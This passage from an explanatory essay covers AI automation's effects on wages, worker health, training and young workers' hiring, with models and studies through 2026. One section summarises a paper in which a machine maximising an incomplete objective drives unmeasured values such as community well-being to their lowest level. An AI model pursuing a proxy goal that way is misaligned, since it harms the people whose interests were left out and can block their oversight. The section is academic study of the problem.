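The model also implies, though he doesn't discuss it, that employers would still have a reason to look after workers after full automation, but that this reason wouldn't grow with the economy. A treatment that lets someone do 10 per cent more work saves one unit of compute, which is worth 2 whether total output is 4,000 or 200,000. An employer who keeps the gain would therefore pay up to 2 for the treatment in either case.

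To show that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before and produce as much. If workers outside earned less than that, moving people into the zone would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's seem to conflict because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. In the earlier table with 9 units of capital, wages rise from 1 to 4 and then fall back to 1, which is a quarter of their peak but no lower than they were without machines. A similar fall occurs in Restrepo's own model if AI becomes capable of tasks suddenly while compute is plentiful. Workers with a rare skill earn a premium while machines can't do their last remaining task, and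 lose that premium as soon as machines can.

The zone would also have to produce its own food. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce minerals or land can lower wages. This is what happened in the nutrition example when subsistence rose from 4 to 5. Restrepo answers that AI will help to supply more energy and usable land, and that wages and land income combined would still not fall. But wages alone could fall, which would leave people who own no land worse off.

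The result would change if there were an essential task that machines could never do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work includes such a task, and that people who do physical work always receive a fixed share of income, say 30 per cent. Once AI does all the other work, wages remain 30 per cent of output, so they grow with the economy. If abundant AI could instead partly make up for a lack of physical work, labour's share would not be fixed and could still fall towards zero.

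### A smaller share can be a higher wage

In the baseline of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of output. This is similar to the earlier example of relative disempowerment, in which people's income rose while their share fell.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest average wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share was above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, so more automation should raise wages by lowering the share. They attribute about 16 per cent of US wage growth since 1954 to the falling labour share, which dropped from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019.

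These estimates look fragile because they seem to depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's formula, a fall of one percentage point in labour's share changes output per hour by about $\ln k$ per cent, where $k$ is capital per hour of work. If $k$ is 100 dollars, that is a gain of 4.6 per cent, but writing the same amount as 0.1 thousand dollars turns it into a loss of 2.3 per cent. The general point that the share can fall while wages rise doesn't depend on the estimates. Autor and Kausik also warn that an average can hide large losses, and that wages would fall with the share if companies were using market power to take more of the income.

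In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes a prediction by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He argues that capital's share could rise from about 30 per cent to 60 or 70 per cent and then stop, because people invest only while the return is high enough, and rapid progress in AI lowers the return by making recent machines obsolete. In his view, labour's share reaches zero only if machines and people are perfect substitutes or capital grows without limit.

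Albrecht says that labour would become worthless if AI were a perfect substitute for it. In Restrepo's model, workers would still earn what it costs to have a machine do the same work, and labour's share of income falls to zero only as compute keeps growing. Albrecht also expects scarce land or energy to limit investment. That scarcity could stop capital from taking all income, but it might benefit landowners more than workers.

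### Goods people value because people make them

Concert-goers may want a human singer even if a robot can make exactly the same sound. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell, an economist, shows that even a mild taste of this kind could in theory keep labour's share high. Suppose the satisfaction people get from $K$ units of machine-made goods and $L$ units of human work is

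$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only up to 1, so people could live well without any human work. But people eventually have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them. If $L$ stays at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to people, spending changes as follows.

| Machine-made goods | Share of spending that goes to human work |
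|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The essay still concludes that labour's share will probably fall towards zero, because human work won't be the only thing that stays scarce. Natural beaches, for example, will stay scarce too. Countries at war and companies in court may always want more machines than their opponents have. Some people will want almost unlimited capital to live longer or to create happy artificial minds. Seeing a human performer also takes time that people could spend on something else. If AI entertainment becomes good enough, they may not go to the concert even if it's free, much as few people today would choose a free horse ride over a car to get to work.

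The market for human performance is also small now. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and the sector's wages come to less than 0.6 per cent. A few stars might receive most of the money. Forethought takes no position on whether wages would rise or fall in absolute terms, but considers it possible that they would fall to zero.

Societies can also reserve jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. A theatre would still have a reason to protect an actor's voice, and a court would still have a reason to train its judges. It is less clear who would have a similar reason to look after people without such jobs.

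### When an objective leaves people out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a powerful machine pursues a goal that leaves out something people value. Its example is a website whose owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The owners can't easily measure variety or well-being, so they tell the machine to maximise revenue and engagement quality.

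The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and the owners' satisfaction is the sum of the scores. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the machine raises the first two, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20. It continues because it can still improve its own goal, and it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start.

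Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, everything its goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. They assume that everything people value uses up resources, so the machine can always move a little from something outside its goal to improve something inside it. They also give conditions under which people end up worse off without limit. The main ones are that the lowest possible level of something outside the goal is bad enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable.

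A firm that cares only about output does not count its workers' health as a goal. It will cut their health to the lowest level only if spending on health reduces output, and often that spending raises output. Suppose the firm has 100 to divide between production and its workers' health. Spending $s$ on health takes $s$ away from production but makes the workers more productive, so output is $100 - s + g\sqrt{s}$, where $g$ measures how much better health adds to output.

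| How much health adds ($g$) | Spending on health | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 116 |
| 4 | 4 | 104 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the firm spends 16 on health, even though it places no value on health itself, because spending up to that point raises output. The proof's assumption therefore fails. If AI does the work and workers' health adds nothing to output, every pound spent on health is a pound less for production. The assumption then holds, and health spending falls to its lowest possible level.

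That level need not be zero, since a safety law or a state income can raise it. The theorem also describes a single machine that pursues one fixed goal as far as it can. A real economy has many owners with different goals, some owners care about their workers, and voters can change the rules.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything outside its goal, which is difficult because nobody can list everything people value. The other is to keep revising the goal to include whatever people care about most at the time. In their model, this makes people better off as long as the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from revising the goal. A parliament that updates its labour laws every few years does something similar, but may be too slow if AI transforms an industry within months.

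## Up to December 2026: what automation has done to workers' health, pay and training

If employers look after workers because it raises output, we should expect them to spend less on workers whose jobs a machine can do. Job cuts alone don't show that this is happening, because a firm can dismiss half its clerks and look after the rest as well as before. If a dismissed clerk gets into debt and starts drinking, the harm is real, but it shows how much the job mattered to the clerk, not whether employers have become less willing to spend on their staff.

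Health records can also be misleading. When a robot takes over welding, fewer workers burn their hands, even if the factory's safety budget hasn't changed. The best test would compare what employers spend on each worker before and after automation. Such data are rare, so most of the evidence is about injuries, deaths and jobs.

### Fewer injuries at work

The longest record comes from industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble and pack. By 2016 American manufacturers had about 13 robots for every thousand workers. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) studied injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year, mostly in dangerous industries, between 2005 and 2011. They estimated how many robots each area had from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later installed nationwide.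 A local boom might increase both robots and injuries, so they used only the part of the increase in robots predicted by robot use in the same industries in Europe.

Where there were 1.34 more robots per thousand workers, workplaces had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 7.1. Manufacturing had 1.75 fewer, and there was no clear effect in other industries. Injuries had not been falling faster in the late 1990s in the areas that gained more robots after 2005, which makes it more likely that the robots were responsible.

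Injuries that kept people off work did not clearly fall, although firms may record these less reliably. Most of the decline was in injuries after which people stayed at work on lighter duties or moved to another job.

Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, studied records from 33 American states. When robot exposure rose by 10 per cent, non-fatal injuries fell by 0.9 per cent but deaths at work rose by 1.3 per cent. Between 1996 and 2010 that came to about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year. Using standard estimates of what such harms cost, Ang and colleagues valued the reduction in injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the additional deaths at $262 million to $516 million.

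The estimate of 42 extra deaths a year is hard to explain. Another researcher read the official descriptions of deaths at work and found only 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. If robots caused as many deaths as estimated, most must have happened indirectly. Ang and colleagues found a clear rise in deaths involving tools, ladders and other equipment, so perhaps people who work around robots take on riskier tasks. But something else in the more automated states could have made work deadlier.

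Studies from other countries haven't found the same rise in deaths. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, summarises research on 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries between 2011 and 2019. A 10 per cent increase in robots per worker was associated with 1.96 per cent fewer injuries and 0.07 per cent fewer deaths. The association was strongest in technology-intensive industries and in countries that protect workers well. In Chinese cities, the spread of robots between 2013 and 2019 reduced serious workplace accidents and deaths, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics.

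None of this shows that employers began to spend more on safety. Gihleb and colleagues measured injuries per worker, so the fall doesn't come simply from having fewer workers, but it could come from having fewer dangerous jobs. In the areas with more robots, the share of people in very physical occupations was about 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. A factory owner who buys a welding robot to save money also reduces the number of welders who get burned. The pursuit of output can therefore improve safety, at least for those who keep their jobs, without any spending on workers.

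### More deaths outside work

In the same American areas where injuries fell, other kinds of harm increased. Gihleb and colleagues found that 1.34 more robots per thousand workers raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 per cent. People also reported about half a day more of poor mental health a month, compared with an average of 3.7 days. The actual increase in robots between 2005 and 2011 was only 0.37 per thousand workers, which would account for a rise of about 3 per cent in these deaths. Suicides did not clearly increase.

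O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found in *Death by Robots?* that automation raised the overall death rate of Americans aged 45 to 54 between 1993 and 2007. They found evidence of more deaths from overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, though the pattern varied with age and sex. Each additional robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and four more per 100,000 women of the same age, according to Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

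These results can both be true because they describe different people. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and 70 injuries a year. Robots replace 200 workers and reduce the annual injury rate from 7 to 6 per 100, so the remaining 800 have 48 injuries a year. If two of the 200 who left later die of overdoses, the deaths appear in the town's statistics but not in the factory's. The owner saves money on injuries and doesn't have to pay for the overdoses.

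Lost jobs can damage health in several ways. American workers often get health insurance from their employers, and Yale Daily News (2022) reports that the loss of manufacturing jobs with insurance led people to see doctors less often. Researchers have linked this to more deaths from cancer and heart disease. O'Brien suggested to the newspaper that young people who might once have taken a factory job now have fewer chances to get ahead and "perhaps, less reason to invest in their own health". In that case workers, rather than employers, would have lost a reason to spend on health, but the death rates don't show whether this happened.

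Plant closures show more clearly what losing work can do, because they are sudden and their dates are known. O'Brien and others compared American counties where a car-assembly plant closed between 1999 and 2016 with counties where one stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid deaths were 8.6 per 100,000 people higher, an increase of 85 per cent, according to slides from the Institute for Research on Poverty (2023). The increase was largest among white men of working age. But a closure is a much bigger shock than a few new robots, and not every plant closed because of automation.

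O'Brien and colleagues found that automation raised deaths among middle-aged men less in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The difference was clearest for overdoses and suicides. *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, adds that the states with the most generous programmes used some of the money for drug treatment. Automation raised deaths more in states that weaken unions or have low minimum wages. Generous states differ from others in many ways, so the programmes may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is some evidence against the third step of the claim, that nothing else will protect people once their work is no longer needed.

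Ang and colleagues found in hospital records that a 10 per cent rise in robots reduced stays for injuries by 2.4 per cent, and that stays for mental illness and for alcohol and drug abuse also fell. Some of the fall may reflect people who lost their insurance and avoided hospital even when ill, but injury stays also fell by 1.9 per cent among privately insured patients, so lost insurance can't explain all of it. The gains went mainly to young people, while middle-aged people spent more time in hospital, particularly for conditions related to despair. This fits the deaths that O'Brien and colleagues found in that age group.

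Germany used even more robots than the United States, but Gihleb and colleagues didn't find the same harm there. They followed 6,228 Germans from 1994 to 2016 and compared each person's health as robots spread through the industry where that person had worked in 1994. A typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) reduced the share of people with a disability by about 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 6.4 per cent. They found no clear effect on mental health or life satisfaction. An earlier study of similar German data did find worse mental health, so the effect on mental health isn't settled.

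The difference probably arose because German factory workers mostly kept their jobs. Gihleb and colleagues cite research by Wolfgang Dauth and others, who found that exposed workers who retrained were less likely than others to become unemployed. Manufacturing shrank because young people went into services instead, not because older workers had to move. So robots seem to damage mental health mainly by putting people out of work, rather than by making the remaining work worse.

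This explanation fits China less well. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that robots were associated with worse physical and mental health among manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, even though the Chinese city study had found fewer accidents. There was no clear effect on those aged 35 to 45. The workers studied still had manufacturing jobs, so job loss can't be the direct cause, though fear of it might be.

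### Firms that automate and spend less on training

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of training. *Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Brunello, Rückert and colleagues, 2023) uses survey data from 2018 to 2020 on 7,899 firms in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Firms reported how much they spent on training and which new technologies they used, from a list that varied by industry. Manufacturers, for example, answered questions about robots, 3D printing, connected devices, and big data or AI.

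After firms introduced at least one of these technologies, they invested less in training per employee than other firms did. This is what we would expect if the claim were true, and it applies to people who still have jobs.

Adopting firms may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. Brunello and colleagues concluded that the direction of the result would stay the same if these hidden differences mattered as much as the observed ones. They also estimated how training and technology together affect production. Both made firms more productive, but training added less where firms used more of the technology. In the terms of the opening section, $\partial Y/\partial s$ fell as use of the technology rose but stayed above zero. Training and these technologies are therefore imperfect substitutes.

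The same study found that cheaper technology leads firms to employ more people, and that total training rises as a result. For example, a firm that cuts training from £300 to £280 per employee but grows from 100 to 110 employees spends £30,800 on training in total, up from £30,000. The automated factory in the opening section did the opposite, employing fewer people and spending more on each.

Lower spending may also exaggerate the loss of skill. If a firm replaces a £500 classroom course with a £100 online one, it spends less, but its workers may learn just as much. A firm might instead hire people who already have the skills, or use more temporary staff, who usually get less training. The training then still happens, but the worker or another employer pays for it.

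New technology does not always reduce training. Brunello and colleagues cite a study of call centres in 14 countries between 2003 and 2006, which found that some computer and communication systems, though not all, were associated with more training. Their own result combines AI with drones, online platforms and several other tools, so AI alone might have had a different effect. The result also predates ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (software that writes text and code) into general use at the end of 2022.

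An older survey suggests that managers weren't planning to train people for the change. In 2018 research that Brunello and colleagues cite, 74 per cent of 1,200 American executives said they would use AI to automate tasks over the next few years, but only 3 per cent planned to increase spending on training significantly.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The strongest evidence on generative AI comes from ADP, which handles payroll for American firms. Using its records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) followed 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks generative AI could help with or take over, and divided the ranking into five equal groups.

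| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

There is no sign of widespread job losses. But young people's employment in exposed jobs fell from an index of 100 to 89, when it would have risen to 110 if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure. An earlier version of the study reported 13 per cent using a different calculation, so comparing that figure with 19 per cent overstates how fast the gap has grown. More experienced workers show no similar gap.

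Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly does the task, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly helps, especially for experienced workers. This gives some support to the view that AI built to work with people is better for jobs, though the records cover one company's product, and people may use AI differently at work.

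The decline may have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which could have led technology companies to stop hiring. Remote work could also play a part. Many exposed jobs are easy to do from home, but beginners find it harder to learn from colleagues there, which gives firms less reason to hire them. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for remote work and interest rates or leave out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

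Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for how much education each occupation requires. Exposed jobs tend to require more education, so anything that weakened demand for young graduates would produce a similar pattern. AI itself may have weakened that demand, in which case controlling for education hides part of its effect. The payroll data aren't enough to tell whether AI or something else was responsible.

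Some exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They had roughly returned to their earlier relative level by November 2022, so the later fall isn't simply a return to normal. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. Stanford's policy institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar falls since 2022 in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

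### Fewer beginners, or less reason to train them

Even if AI is the cause, a fall in hiring doesn't show that employers have lost interest in the workers they keep. The payroll study found that firms adjusted the number of people they employ and not base pay. That resembles the nutrition model in the previous section, in which cheaper AI leaves employers paying the same wage to fewer people. (It could still hide a fall in pay for a given ability, if firms now hire only the best applicants at the old rate.)

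Hiring a beginner is often an investment in training, because the firm loses money at first and expects to make it back later. Suppose a trainee earns £30,000 in the first year and does work worth £22,000. The firm loses £8,000 that year, but if the later gains are worth £15,000 today, it comes out £7,000 ahead. AI could stop the firm from hiring the trainee in two ways.

| | Value of first-year work | What the firm invests | Later gains to the firm | Does the firm hire? |
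|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £22,000 | £8,000 | £15,000 | Yes |
| AI does the beginner's work cheaply | £10,000 | £20,000 | £15,000 | No |
| The firm expects AI to take the senior job too | £22,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 | No |

In the second row, the firm still wants skilled people but can no longer use a beginner's routine work to pay for the training. In the third, skill is now worth less to the firm because a machine may soon take over the job, as in the automation hazard calculation. Only the third row shows the general loss of interest in people that the warning about AI describes, but young people don't get hired in either case.

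So far the second row fits the payroll data better. Experienced workers' employment hasn't fallen behind in exposed occupations, and has grown in some where AI helps people. But firms may keep people they have trained even when they no longer plan to train replacements, so this could change as older workers retire.

If firms all stop hiring beginners, they may later run short of experts because, as Carvalho said, people who skip the dull early work may never learn the harder work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". A single firm can hope to hire experts whom others have trained, just as factory owners once hoped that others would pay for schools. This is still theory, and it will take years to see whether the shortage appears.

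The payroll study reports headcount, hiring and base pay, but not spending on training, health insurance or parental leave, which employers might cut first if they had less reason to care for existing staff. It also doesn't show whether AI monitoring has reduced pay or made work more stressful, although the model of idling in the previous section predicts lower pay. Brunello and colleagues did measure spending per worker, but before generative AI. The evidence shows that firms trained each worker somewhat less when they adopted earlier digital technology, and that they now hire fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. It doesn't yet show that generative AI has led employers to spend less on the people they still employ.

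### Learning less while using AI

Kulveit and colleagues expected people to stop learning skills they think a machine will soon have. Testing this would require tracking what pupils and workers choose to study as their expectations of AI change. Two recent papers examine related questions but don't measure those choices.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, by Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), describes a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were not clearly faster or more productive, and scored 17 per cent lower on later tests of understanding, code reading and debugging. Developers who asked the AI for explanations, or adapted its suggestions by hand, kept more of the skill than those who let it do the work. AI can therefore reduce learning even among people who intend to learn, because they get less practice.

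Aouad and colleagues then built a model to show how this could reduce output as well as skill. In their model, a worker's output is the sum of their skill, effort and AI assistance, and people put in less effort when they have more help. Suppose everyone aims to do at least 10 units of work. Without AI, beginners have skill worth 2 units and add 8 through effort, while experts have skill worth 12 and do 12 units with almost no effort. If half the staff are experts, average output is 11.

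Now suppose AI adds 1 unit of help. Beginners reduce their effort to 7 and still produce 10, while experts produce 13. Nobody produces less at a given level of skill. But if beginners practise less and only a quarter of the staff become experts, average output falls to 10.75. A trial of a few weeks would miss this, because it would end before the number of experts changed. The result depends on how strongly practice affects skill, and the figures are invented.

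An employer could prevent some of this loss by making beginners do certain tasks without AI, and Aouad and colleagues recommend remedial training where knowledge is critical. But the employer would have to accept slower work now, and another firm might benefit from the beginners' expertise later.

Peterson (2025) argues in *Training for Obsolescence?* that AI makes some skills both easier to teach and less valuable at work. Schools may therefore be tempted to teach skills that are losing their value. Pupils can learn programming faster with an AI tutor, for example, while AI takes over much of the routine code that beginners used to write. In a small survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would help to teach various skills. Peterson compared their ratings for 90 skills with a ranking, produced with AI language models, of how easily AI could replace each skill within five to ten years. The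 skills that educators thought AI would help most to teach tended to rank as easier to replace, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The evidence, which comes from twenty educators and a machine's forecast, is weak. But if Peterson is right, schools that judge AI by how quickly pupils learn could spend more time on skills that employers will soon stop paying for. Pupils would then invest too much in those skills, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect them to invest too little.
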